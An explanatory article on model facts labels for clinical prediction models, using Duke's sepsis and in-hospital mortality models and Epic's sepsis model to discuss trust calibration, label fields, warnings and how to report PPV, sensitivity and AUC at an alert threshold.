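# Model facts labels: telling clinicians how far to trust a medical AI model

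## What a model facts label is and what trust calibration means

A model facts label is a one-page summary of a clinical prediction model, written for the clinicians who act on the model's output. It lists what the model predicts and for which patients, how well it performs, and when to use it and when not to. Such models are a kind of clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians predictions, alerts or recommendations about a patient. A typical model takes vital signs and blood results from the health record and calculates a risk score, such as a 20% chance of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). The doctor or nurse who sees that score usually had no part in building the model and has not read the research behind it. A team at Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina published the first labels in 2020 and based the layout on product information for food, drugs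 and medical devices.

### The question about intensive care

The label grew out of a Duke model that estimates, around the time of admission, the chance that an adult patient will die during the hospital stay. Brajer, Cozzi and colleagues (2020) describe in *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* how they trained it on 43,180 hospitalizations and then tested it on later patients at the same hospital and at two community hospitals. It ranked patients well, with an AUC between 0.84 and 0.89. The AUC is the chance that a random patient who dies has a higher score than a random patient who survives (0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, 1 is perfect). The team agreed that a high score would prompt early talks about goals of care, meaning what the patient wants from treatment, and would bring in palliative care specialists sooner.

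Then, in a meeting about workflow, someone asked whether the model could also triage patients for the intensive care unit (ICU). Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, recall that the harm was not obvious at first. A model that finds the patients most likely to die might seem to find those who most need intensive care. An older story about pneumonia changed the team's mind.

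*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that set out to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk ones and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks predicted most accurately. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method whose weights a person can read and change. The project also tested a system that produced readable if-then rules, and one of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying.

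The rule matched the data because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to the ICU, where treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Outside hospital, their risk is much higher. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would therefore send asthmatics home without the treatment that had produced their low scores.

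The researchers dropped the neural networks. They could have fixed the asthma problem, but they couldn't see what similar patterns the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have looked safe because they got more aggressive care. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer, readable type of model to 14,199 patients from one of the project's datasets and found the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients, and the team suspected that more aggressive care was again the cause.

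The Duke model could cause the same problem because it predicts death under the care that patients usually receive. Someone with a dangerous but treatable condition, who would normally go to the ICU and survive, can get a low score. A clinician who used that score to decide who needs the ICU would turn away a patient who needed it. Ordinary test figures would not reveal the problem, because the patients in the test data also received the usual care. A model that gives asthmatics low scores therefore gets a better AUC. A clinician who sees only the score cannot tell that the prediction, though accurate, is the wrong basis for deciding who needs the ICU.

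Brajer and colleagues responded with a one-page fact sheet, published in February 2020 in the style of an over-the-counter drug label. It warns against using the model to prioritize patients for the ICU or to limit care. The only proper use, they wrote, was to find high-risk patients for services they would otherwise have received later or not at all. This use can still lead to less care, because a patient may choose less treatment after a talk about goals of care. Sendak and colleagues name "intensity of care" among the things the team hoped to settle early. Presumably this differs from the prohibited limiting of care because the patient has a say in the decision.

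### A page for the person who acts on the score

Sendak and colleagues followed in March 2020 with a label for a sepsis model and a general argument for labels. Their stated aim is for front-line clinicians to know "how, when, how not, and when not" to use a model's output in their decisions. They point out that publications on machine learning models rarely discuss how and when not to use the output. The sepsis label therefore has performance figures, directions for use and a section of warnings, including one against using the model in an ICU without further evaluation.

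The team had noticed two problems. The first was that hype had led users to think the tools were more powerful than they were. In an article for the American College of Radiology (ACR) in January 2022, the Duke group recalled asking a clinician how the sepsis model worked. The clinician answered that it read all the notes looking for signs of sepsis, but the team had trained it only on vital signs, medications, laboratory values and existing illnesses. The second problem was misuse. Once clinicians had some experience with a tool for one purpose, they began to consider it for others, without realizing how narrowly its developers had tested it. Listing a model's inputs addresses the first problem, and listing its improper uses addresses the second. The group had tried teaching the basics of machine learning in workshops, and concluded that clinicians needed something much simpler.

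Two other kinds of document cover some of the same ground for different readers. One is the model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed for machine learning in general in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A card describes a trained model in one or two pages. It covers the type of model, the license, the evaluation data and, most importantly, performance broken down by group, such as by age and sex together. Mitchell and colleagues list developers, policymakers, organizations deciding whether to adopt a model, and people affected by the model as readers. They don't list professionals who must act on a single prediction about one person. In interviews for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), one participant called the standard card "fantastic for an engineer" but was unsure what that engineer's client would need. Another wondered how many people would read all of it in advance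 when they were on the job.

The other document is the reporting checklist for journal articles. The main one for prediction models is TRIPOD, released in 2015, which sets out what researchers should report when they publish a model. Sendak and colleagues do not object to TRIPOD, but they argue that standard information should accompany a model when it is used, because clinicians often use models without consulting the published literature. In the inpatient-death study, Brajer and colleagues followed TRIPOD in the article and also made the fact sheet, because people on the wards needed a different document from the one journal readers needed.

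### Accessible, intelligible, assessable

Giving clinicians a label does not guarantee that it helps them. Sendak and colleagues take their standard here from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who has long argued that transparency is not enough. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) describes transparency as merely putting content in the public domain, where too often it is not accessible, intelligible or assessable to people with less time or knowledge.

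For a clinical model, the three conditions are roughly that the clinician can reach the label while looking at the score (*accessible*), understand it (*intelligible*), and judge whether to believe it (*assessable*). An intelligible label has to make sense to a clinician who may know what a false positive is but not what gradient boosting is. Being assessable is hardest on one page, because clinicians can't check an AUC during a ward round. But a label can state where and on which patients the developers measured performance, and link to the studies, as the Duke sepsis label does. On the first two conditions, clinicians and AI experts interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) similarly said that clinicians may ignore or misunderstand even essential information if it is hard to reach or badly presented.

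There is some evidence from medicines that a one-page summary can meet such a standard. Sendak and colleagues cite the drug facts box, a one-page table that shows how often good and bad outcomes occur with and without a drug. Its inventors, Schwartz and Woloshin, describe a series of studies in *The Drug Facts Box* (2013). In one trial, researchers randomly assigned a nationally representative group of 231 people to see advertisements for two heartburn drugs with either drug facts boxes (109 people) or the standard summary of risks and side effects (122 people). The drugs' names were made up but the data were real, and one drug clearly worked better.

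Wiencke reports in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"* that 70% of the box group recognized the better drug as "a lot more effective", compared with 8% of the other group. Schwartz and Woloshin report that 68% of the box group chose the better drug, compared with 31% of the other group. Both gaps are large, but the gap in choices (37 percentage points) is smaller than the gap in knowledge (62 points). This difference matters for model facts labels because they are meant to change what clinicians do.

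A later trial, with 2,944 people, comes closer to testing the effect of a warning. Some participants saw a brief explanation about drugs that have been shown only to improve a stand-in measure, such as cholesterol level. In that group, 71% chose a drug that reduced heart attacks over one that only lowered cholesterol, compared with 59% of those who did not see the explanation. This suggests that a short warning can change some people's choices, though here it did not change most people's.

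This evidence applies only partly to model facts labels. The participants were members of the public choosing between two drugs, with nothing else to attend to, whereas clinicians see a model's scores repeatedly, in the middle of other work. *Risk communication in tables versus text*, a trial report from 2020, also points out that most studies of fact boxes did not give the control group the same content. In the heartburn trial, people without the box had no figures on benefit, so the result combines the effect of the table with the effect of having the numbers. That combined effect may be what a hospital wants to know if it now gives its clinicians no numbers, but it is not evidence for any particular layout. Schwartz and Woloshin also declared a stake in the matter as founders of a company called Informulary.

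The model facts label had been tested even less. The 2020 paper was a proposal, and it reports no experiment in which clinicians used a label. Sendak and colleagues wrote that the label's structure "requires rigorous testing and evaluation", that they did not mean others to adopt it immediately, and that they hoped other teams would make their own versions. They left open where the label should appear, and what to do when a clinician receives, for example, a text message and does not realize that a model prompted it. The Duke group nevertheless reported in 2022 that every AI tool it built came with a label, and *Accelerating health system innovation* describes the practice as still in place in 2023.

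### Two meanings of calibration

Testing a label rigorously requires stating what a good label would improve. This is awkward to put into words because "calibration" has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

*Discrimination* is how well a model ranks patients who will have the outcome above patients who will not. The AUC measures only this. *Model calibration* is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 20% risk, about 20% of them have the outcome. A model can be good at one and bad at the other. Suppose a programming error halves every score from a well-calibrated model. The patients are still ranked in the same order, so the AUC stays the same, but every predicted risk is now half what it should be. This is one reason Sendak and colleagues hold that the AUC gives no actionable guidance to a clinician who has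 just received an alert. At Duke, Brajer and colleagues checked calibration separately by plotting predicted risks against observed death rates.

*Trust calibration* concerns the person using the model, and the idea comes from research on autopilots, ships and factories. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines it as the match between a person's trust in an automated system and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, as with the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Trust that falls short of them is distrust, as with the paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Since behaviour is what affects patients, trust calibration for a clinical model means the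 match between how far a clinician relies on the model and how reliable it is. *Overreliance* is following the model when it is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting it when it is right.

A model can be well calibrated even when doctors' trust in it is not. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk of dying in hospital, and 20 of them die. The model is perfectly calibrated for this group. One doctor trusts the score too much and talks to all 100 patients as though they were dying, although 80 will survive. Another doctor, tired of false alarms, trusts it too little and treats all 100 as ordinary admissions. In the Duke data, about 3 in 100 ordinary admissions died, so this doctor is overlooking a risk about seven times as high.

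It can also go the other way. If a model gives 40% to patients of whom only 20% die, its calibration is poor. But a doctor who knows this, and mentally halves the score, relies on it about as far as it deserves. A label could supply that knowledge without anyone touching the model. (Fixing the model would be better.)

On this view, a successful label will sometimes make clinicians trust a model less. O'Neill writes that the proper aim is "well placed trust and well placed mistrust". In *Making Algorithms Trustworthy*, a talk focused on medical algorithms, Spiegelhalter (2018) repeated her warning against simply trying to increase trust. A hospital that judged its labels by whether clinicians followed more alerts could reward overreliance.

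Trust can also be right for one task and wrong for another. Lee and See use the term *functional specificity* for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between a system's functions. The person who asked about ICU triage may have been right to trust the Duke model as a prompt for talks about goals of care. Trusting it for triage too would have been dangerous, because nobody had tested it for that decision. A label that warned about that specific use might prevent this mistake, but a figure for overall accuracy would not.

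Whether a label calibrates trust depends on more than whether clinicians understand it. In the framework that Lee and See adopt, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes intentions, and intentions lead to reliance only as far as circumstances allow. A label affects beliefs, the first step. Workload, lack of time and clinicians' confidence in their own judgement affect later steps. A clinician could therefore answer every question about the label correctly and still follow the model when it is wrong, so a test of trust calibration has to record what clinicians do with the model's score.

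## Filling in the label, field by field

The Duke sepsis label has seven sections: the model's name, locale and version; a summary; the mechanism; validation and performance; uses and directions; warnings; and other information. The model, Deep Sepsis, runs inside a hospital application called Sepsis Watch. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes how the emergency department uses it and includes an earlier version of the label. Every hour the software calculates a score for each adult patient. If the score passes 60%, or the patient already meets the criteria for sepsis, a nurse from the rapid response team calls the emergency physician, who decides whether to treat.

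A simple way to judge an entry is to ask whether changing it would change what the nurse or physician does. Quite a few entries that look informative fail this test.

### Name, summary and mechanism

The name, locale and version should tell a clinician whether the label describes the software in use at their hospital. "Deep Sepsis, version 1.0, Duke University Hospital" is specific enough, but "Sepsis prediction tool" is too vague because a hospital may have two of them or may have recently updated one. The locale matters because the performance figures are local. Sendak and colleagues compare these figures with the data on local bacteria that guide a hospital's choice of antibiotics, and want a new label whenever another hospital adopts the model.

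The summary should let the clinician decide whether the score answers the question at hand. "Uses advanced machine learning to support early sepsis care" could describe dozens of products. The 2019 sheet is much better: the model estimates the probability that a patient "will meet sepsis criteria within the next 4 hours". A nurse can see from this that a low score at noon does not rule out sepsis that evening. The summary's other two sentences name the developer and the company that licensed the model. Those facts belong further down the page, though they should be included so that readers can find out about commercial interests.

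The mechanism section has eight short entries, two of which, the source and type of the input data, share a row in the table. The table's usable entries restate what the Duke team published about Deep Sepsis. Its vague entries are made up, except for the figure of 32 million data points, which the team reported.

| Entry | Vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Sepsis | Meets this hospital's sepsis criteria within the next 4 hours |
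| Output | Risk score | A percentage; patients above 60% appear in red |
| Target population | Hospital patients | Adults in the emergency department |
| Time of prediction | Real time | Every hour, from arrival |
| Input data (source and type) | Health record data | From the electronic health record: existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and medications; no clinical notes |
| Training data | Over 32 million data points | Adults admitted through Duke University Hospital's emergency department, October 2014 to December 2015 |
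| Model type | AI | Recurrent neural network; gives no reasons for a score |

The outcome needs particular care here because doctors have no single accepted definition of sepsis, and experts who review the same cases often disagree. A physician who uses a broader definition than the model's will think it has missed patients the team never trained it to find.

The time of prediction can mislead even when it sounds precise. Duke's inpatient-death model predicts risk "at time of admission", meaning it uses only data recorded before the order to admit the patient. But when Brajer and colleagues ran it live, the software calculated scores once a day, at 5 a.m., so a score appeared between 5 and 29 hours after admission. That's soon enough to plan a talk about goals of care but too late to choose the patient's first ward, so a usable entry would include the delay.

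The list of inputs corrects false beliefs about what a model can see, such as the Duke clinician's belief that Deep Sepsis read the notes. It can also show how far the score depends on what clinicians have already done. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *DIHI Mortality Model Information/Evaluation*, a reference page for a later set of models that predict death, explains that one kind of input is whether staff have collected a sample for a laboratory test, even if the result isn't back, because collecting it may reflect a clinician's suspicion. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), researchers who studied a sepsis model from the software company Epic suspect that its data contain similar traces of doctors' suspicions. With a model of this kind, a doctor who orders tests out of worry and then sees the score rise may take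 the rise as independent confirmation, when it partly reflects the doctor's own worry. Adding "Includes tests ordered, as well as their results" to the label would be enough to warn them.

The training data entry should let a clinician check whether a patient resembles those the model was trained on. In *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues (2020) trained Deep Sepsis only on patients admitted through the emergency department, and excluded those who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival. Sepsis Watch, however, scores everyone in the department, including people who will go home that night. The count of data points, though large, does not show this difference.

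The model type is probably the least useful entry for a clinician. The Duke team pointed out that doctors routinely rely on laboratory tests without knowing how they work. The only practical consequence of using a neural network here is that nobody can look up why a score is high, which the 2019 sheet lists among its warnings.

### Validation and performance

In Duke's current template, this section is a table with a row for each group of patients the model was tested on. The rows cover the training data, past patients at the same hospital, patients from a later period, patients scored live, patients at other hospitals, and the target population. The columns are prevalence (the share of patients who have the outcome), AUC, sensitivity (the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags), and positive predictive value, or PPV (the share of flagged patients who have the outcome). Sensitivity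 and PPV depend on where the hospital sets its alert threshold. The table has no column for calibration.

The rows should let a clinician decide whether anyone has tested the model in conditions like today's. "Validated, with excellent accuracy" is too vague to help. The 2019 sheet lists an AUC of 0.88 on a random fifth of the 2014–2015 patients and 0.94 on emergency visits between March and August 2018. The second test covered emergency visits in general, presumably including many people well enough to go home, who are easy to rank below the sick ones, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the model improved. Listing the two numbers without describing each group would be misleading.

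For live testing, the sheet has only "TBD". Keeping the empty row is useful because it shows that the team had no live result to report. Sendak and colleagues expected teams to fill in some sections over time. The row for other hospitals is one example. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the model in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system.

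It also matters who measured the performance. Epic's health record software had 42% of the US acute care market in 2024, according to TechTarget, so its models reach many wards. Epic reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model, but an independent test found 0.63. Lohachab, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *SMART*, cite this gap as a reason to record claimed and validated figures separately. Their sample card, for a model that predicts flare-ups of chronic lung disease, marks four figures as claimed and the validated ones as pending. A hospital could do the same by adding a "measured by" column to the Duke table.

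Clinicians also need at least one performance figure that relates to their own work. One of the later Duke models has an AUC of 0.87, but the same reference page also gives a figure that a doctor can use to plan a morning: when the model catches half of the patients who will die in hospital, it raises 4.7 false alarms for every true one.

### Uses and directions

This section should state what to do when the score is high, which "supports clinical decision-making" does not. The 2019 sheet gives an example of proper use, identifying high-risk patients for further evaluation, and adds that the model "is not a diagnostic for sepsis". A fully usable entry would also name the people and the action. For example, when the score is above 60%, the rapid response nurse phones the emergency physician, who examines the patient and decides about treatment. Naming them shows that the label has two readers.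 The nurse sees the score, but the emergency physicians at Duke did not see the application and heard about the risk only by telephone.

Under "before using this model", the label calls for prospective tests on local data. That is good advice for the hospital, but a nurse on a night shift cannot run a validation study. A better entry for the nurse would record that the hospital has done these tests, and when.

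### Warnings

The March 2020 label has four warnings:

- Use the model only in settings where someone has evaluated it.
- Do not use it after a patient's first episode of sepsis.
- Do not use it in an intensive care unit without further evaluation.
- Do not let it assign treatment automatically.

The second and third follow from how the team built the model. They trained it to find the first episode of sepsis in a hospital stay, so nobody knows how accurate it is for a patient who has recovered from one infection and may be developing another. They also didn't train or test it on patients in intensive care. In Bedoya and colleagues' data, the record of a patient without sepsis stopped when the patient moved to the ICU. The software might still produce a score for a patient in the ICU, and it would look like any other score.

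Besides the warning about intensive care, the 2019 sheet lists use "throughout inpatient encounters" without further evaluation as inappropriate. This would rule out simply extending the alerts from the emergency department to the wards.

The figures explain the warning about automatic treatment. At the 60% threshold the PPV was 20%, so only one in five flagged patients had sepsis. A system that started treatment at every alert would treat four patients without sepsis for each one with it. (A reader could easily take "above 60%" to mean that most flagged patients will develop sepsis, which is another reason to print the PPV beside the threshold.)

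Many warnings are too general to change anyone's behavior. "Use clinical judgment", for example, applies to every tool in the hospital. Duke's page for the later mortality models is more specific. It includes the question "Can I use this model to inform admission decisions?", and the answer begins "No". The model predicts deaths under standard care, so it stops being valid if clinicians use it to change care dramatically. This is the same problem as in the question about ICU triage, explained briefly enough to read between two patients.

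The same page also tells clinicians to disregard a score that doesn't match their clinical intuition, which seems wrong. Clinicians who followed this advice would use the model only when it agreed with them, so it could never correct their mistakes. It would be better for the label to list specific situations in which the score is unreliable, and to ask clinicians to look at the patient again when they disagree with the score.

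A good warning is one the clinician can check against the chart. Lohachab and colleagues' sample card excludes children, patients without a confirmed diagnosis of chronic lung disease, and patients whose records don't go back far enough, all of which anyone can check in a minute. The 2019 sepsis sheet is weaker on when to stop using the model altogether. Its criteria are that staff raise concerns or that performance "deteriorates due to data shifts or population changes", but nurses can't observe a data shift. A usable version would include a threshold and the person responsible for acting on it, for example: "If fewer than 1 in 10 flagged patients had sepsis last month, the sepsis lead switches off the alerts."

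### Other information, and the longer label of 2025

The last section lists sources of further information. The 2019 sheet links to a paper about the model and to research on the criteria for sepsis. A clinician should be able to decide from this section where to look or whom to ask, and "See the published literature" is too vague to help. For most clinicians, a telephone number would be more useful than any reference.

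The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* says the team added "a few additional fields" because of a federal rule, which from January 2025 required 31 items of information about AI products distributed by health record vendors. The institute's *Model Facts* template has a new section summarizing how fairness was addressed at four stages, from choosing the problem to maintaining the model. Another new section, on monitoring, has six entries, including the criteria for updating the model. There are also entries for sensitive attributes (such as race) among the inputs, for who funded the model, and for who carried out the external testing. The new template keeps the 2019 sheet's line about discontinuing use.

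Some of these additions fill gaps. Lu, Callahan and colleagues sorted the items in the 2020 label by topic and found none on fairness in model development (*Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*, 2022). The "Intervention prompted by model output" field is useful to clinicians because the entry must name the action itself. The field for whether the model informs, augments or replaces clinical judgment is also useful to them.

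The template's drawback is its length. It has 51 entries, plus a performance table of six rows and six columns. At only ten words each, the entries come to about 500 words without the headings or the table, and a fairness entry that summarizes several stages of a project will need far more than ten. All this probably won't fit on one readable page. Much of the new material is meant for a committee deciding whether to adopt a model, which needs to know who paid for it and how the hospital will monitor fairness. A physician on the telephone with a nurse doesn't need that information. The obvious solution is to put whatever affects a decision about a patient on the first page and the material for the committee on a second.

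### Two other selections

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose working groups include hospitals, technology companies and universities, puts uses and warnings straight after the summary and before the technical facts in its *Applied Model Card Template* (draft, November 2024). This order is better for clinicians than Duke's, which puts the model type and the AUC before the first warning.

CHAI's draft also has no fixed performance measures. It has three groups of metrics (usefulness, fairness and safety), and for each the developer writes a goal, a result, an interpretation and a description of the test. The interpretation is an advantage, because few clinicians can make sense of an AUC on its own. Leaving the measures open also lets the same card cover products that don't produce a risk score. The card has a field for any foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model) inside the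 product. But two companies selling sepsis models could report different measures, and a hospital could not compare them. A developer could also choose whichever measure makes its product look best.

The draft has no field for locale and no line about when to stop using the model. It reads like a card a company writes once for all its customers. The license also fits that approach, since hospitals may share the template but not distribute a modified version. Duke's license lets anyone adapt its label and share the result, which suits a document that every hospital is supposed to localize. CHAI has since moved the card's details and examples to its online registry.

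The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) would ask for much less. In a letter to the US health department in February 2026, RSNA (2026) supported removing the federal requirements, which it said burdened developers without telling users what they needed to know. It named four disclosures that would be useful in the clinic:

- the tool's intended role, such as triage or measurement;
- its intended users and workflows;
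- its intended patients, and those to exclude;
- its known failure modes, and the common situations in which it misses disease.

The list has no performance figures, which seems a mistake. A radiologist who knows a tool's role and weaknesses still can't tell whether half its alerts are right or only one in twenty. But the list does include the situations in which a tool misses disease. Neither Duke's template nor CHAI's has a specific field for these, and they may be the most useful item of all. A sensitivity of 60% means that the model misses four in ten patients with the disease, but it doesn't show which kinds of patient the model tends to miss. A clinician who knows that can tell when a low score shouldn't be reassuring.

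RSNA based its four-item list on the experience of people who use such tools in radiology, and the letter cites no trial of the items. Still, the four items would fit in the top third of a page. With Duke's local performance row and a telephone number added, they would also make a reasonable first page for a sepsis model.

### How much one vendor filled in

Most hospitals don't build their own models, so they depend on what vendors tell them. In March 2021, Lu and colleagues examined the documents that Epic supplied with 12 of its most widely adopted models. They combined 15 reporting guidelines, including the model facts label and the model card, into a list of 220 items, merging requests that overlapped. Four reviewers checked the documents for these items, and a fifth person settled disagreements. The median document contained 39% of the items that applied to it, with a range of 31% to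 47%.

That figure is less bad than it sounds, because 77 of the items appear in only one guideline each and no sensible document would include everything. Judged by the model facts label alone, the documents averaged 74%, the highest score for any of the 15 guidelines. The specific gaps are more worrying than the total. All 12 documents had an AUC and described how to use the model in care, but only eight had the PPV and only five the sensitivity. Four described a test on outside data, and four broke down performance by patient group. None had a calibration plot or any measure of the uncertainty in its figures, and at most one had a warning about when to stop using the model.

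The scoring was also generous. Reviewers gave credit when they were unsure. For the question about testing a model in a new setting, they accepted an instruction for hospitals to contact a support representative.

These results describe documents from 2021, and some have changed since. After its data scientists discussed a draft of the study with the researchers, Epic added confidence intervals, its method for handling missing data, and more detail about its algorithms. But complaints about vendors continue. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a qualitative study from a European network, lists a lack of relevant information from manufacturers among the obstacles for clinicians and calls for mandatory documents similar to the leaflet in a box of medicine.

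A complete document can also be incorrect. Epic's document for its sepsis model, dated December 2016, contained 71% of the model facts items, close to the average for the 12, but the model's AUC turned out to be 0.63 in an independent test.

### Why developers cannot write the warnings alone

Developers know things that hospital staff can't, such as which patients were left out of the training data, but some warnings depend on the hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. Epic's model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses, and more cancer patients. A hospital with a large cancer center therefore needs a warning that a small community hospital may not, and only someone with the local data can write it. The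 developer could warn that performance varies, but that wouldn't tell clinicians much about how far to trust the model at their own hospital.

Other warnings depend on what people are tempted to do with a model. Duke's developers learned that someone might use the inpatient-death model for ICU triage when a colleague asked about it in a meeting. With Sepsis Watch, they learned by watching people use it, so a label written before launch could not have included those lessons. The 2019 paper reports that clinicians may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot and adjusted over time. After a month, the team took the first nurses' feedback to a committee of hospital leaders, who changed several parts of the workflow.

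The work therefore has to be shared. The developer can list exclusions and known failures, the hospital can add what it finds when it tests the model on its own patients, and nurses and doctors can report unplanned uses. Sendak and colleagues propose that a hospital committee approve both the label and the use of the model, much as pharmacy committees oversee medicines and watch for harm.

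## Reporting how well the model performs at the alert threshold

A nurse who gets a sepsis alert needs to know how likely it is to be right and how many patients with sepsis the model misses. The label reports the PPV and the sensitivity to answer these questions, but improving one usually worsens the other. With a lower alert threshold, the model flags more patients with sepsis but also more patients without it. Whoever chooses the threshold can therefore make one of the two figures look excellent.

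The template from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation prevents this by fixing either the sensitivity or the PPV and reporting the other. One column gives the PPV at the threshold where the model flags 60% of patients with the outcome. Another gives the sensitivity at the threshold where 20% of flagged patients have the outcome. Each row gives these figures, along with the prevalence and the AUC, for a different group of patients.

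### What each row adds

The training row is the weakest evidence because the model was fitted to those patients' outcomes. It is mainly useful for comparison with the next row, where a large drop in performance suggests that the model has learned chance patterns in its training data. The local retrospective row should come from past patients whom the developers kept out of training. Bedoya and colleagues, for example, withheld one group of admissions from every method until the final evaluation. A good result here shows that the model works on new patients, but only those from the same hospital and period.

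The local temporal row reports performance in a later period, sometimes with a different mix of patients. Printing the prevalence beside the AUC shows readers when the mix has changed. In Duke's first cohort, 19.0% of admissions developed sepsis, but in the later one 6.4% of emergency visits did, so the two AUCs aren't directly comparable.

The local prospective row comes from scores that the software calculated live from whatever was in the record at the time, so it also reflects problems such as late laboratory results. But once clinicians can see the alerts, their responses can bias the results. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital encounters after four US health systems had switched it on. They counted patients as septic only if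 staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, and the patients also showed signs of organ failure. An alert could prompt a doctor to order the culture and the antibiotics, which would make the alert look correct. Sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years, which is some reassurance. A hospital can avoid the problem by first running the model with the scores hidden from staff.

The external row shows whether the model works outside the hospital that built it. Epic's first sepsis model did badly on this kind of test, and Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* partly explains why. Epic's developers had defined the onset of sepsis as the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to Medicare's and left out scores from patients whom the model flagged only after a clinician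 had acted. An external test can therefore show that a developer's definition made the model look better than it was, as well as reveal differences between hospitals.

The last row is for the target population, the patients the hospital will score. For Sepsis Watch, that is every adult in the emergency department. A hospital often knows how common sepsis is in this group before it knows how accurate the model is there, so the row may at first show only the prevalence. This row and the local prospective one matter most to a nurse who sees an alert. The other rows mainly help a committee decide whether to adopt the model.

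### Why the AUC doesn't help during an alert

An AUC of 0.90 describes how well the model ranks patients with sepsis above patients without it. But the nurse is assessing a single patient, without knowing whether that patient has sepsis. The AUC also summarizes performance over every possible threshold, although the hospital uses only one. It ignores both calibration and prevalence, and Sendak and colleagues point out that ignoring prevalence makes it hard to interpret for rare events.

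Wong and colleagues' results show how little one can learn about alerts from the AUC. They set each health system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases there. In the table below, specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom the model does not flag.

| Health system | Prevalence | AUC | Score giving 60% sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
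| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

MetroHealth has the best AUC, yet a flagged patient there is less likely to have sepsis than a flagged patient in Oregon, where the AUC is 0.85. An older and simpler model had an even larger gap between AUC and PPV. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) reports an AUC of 0.953 and a PPV of 5.8% at the chosen threshold, which means about one alert in 17 was correct.

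The AUC is still useful to a committee comparing two models on the same patients, but it's often the only figure available. *Artificial intelligence based predictive models for early sepsis detection in intensive care*, a 2026 review, found that studies reported the AUC most often and were inconsistent in reporting PPV and sensitivity at a set threshold. One clinician interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* said that a model with an AUC of 0.88 still isn't good if its balance between sensitivity and specificity is wrong for the question at hand.

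### A worked example

In this invented example, a hospital has 10,000 admissions, and 500 of the patients (5%) have sepsis. At the alert threshold, the model has a sensitivity of 60% and a PPV of 20%.

1. The model flags 60% of the 500 patients with sepsis, which is 300, and misses 200.
2. Those 300 are 20% of all alerts, so there are 300 / 0.20 = 1,500 alerts, of which 1,200 are false.
3. Of the 9,500 patients without sepsis, the model leaves 9,500 − 1,200 = 8,300 unflagged. The specificity is 8,300 / 9,500, or about 87.4%.

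Now suppose the hospital extends the model to a ward where only 1% of patients have sepsis, and the sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Among 10,000 patients on this ward, 100 have sepsis and the model flags 60 of them. It also flags about 1,250 of the 9,900 patients without sepsis, or about 12.6%.

| | 5% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 500 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 300 | 60 |
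| False alerts | 1,200 | about 1,250 |
| All alerts | 1,500 | about 1,310 |
| PPV | 20% | about 4.6% |

Only one alert in 22 is now correct. The ward's nurses get almost as many alerts as before, but only a fifth as many are for patients with sepsis. The AUC can stay the same because it doesn't depend on how common sepsis is.

The general formula, a form of Bayes' rule that *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* sets out for mammograms, is:

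PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

For the first group of patients this gives 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.12), or 20%. For the ward it gives 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.125), or about 4.6%.

Results from a real hospital network were close to those of the invented one. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied the second Epic model in three Massachusetts hospitals, where it was running silently. At their threshold, sensitivity was 62% and specificity was 87.6%. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of hospital stays, and the PPV was 14.5%, between the two invented figures.

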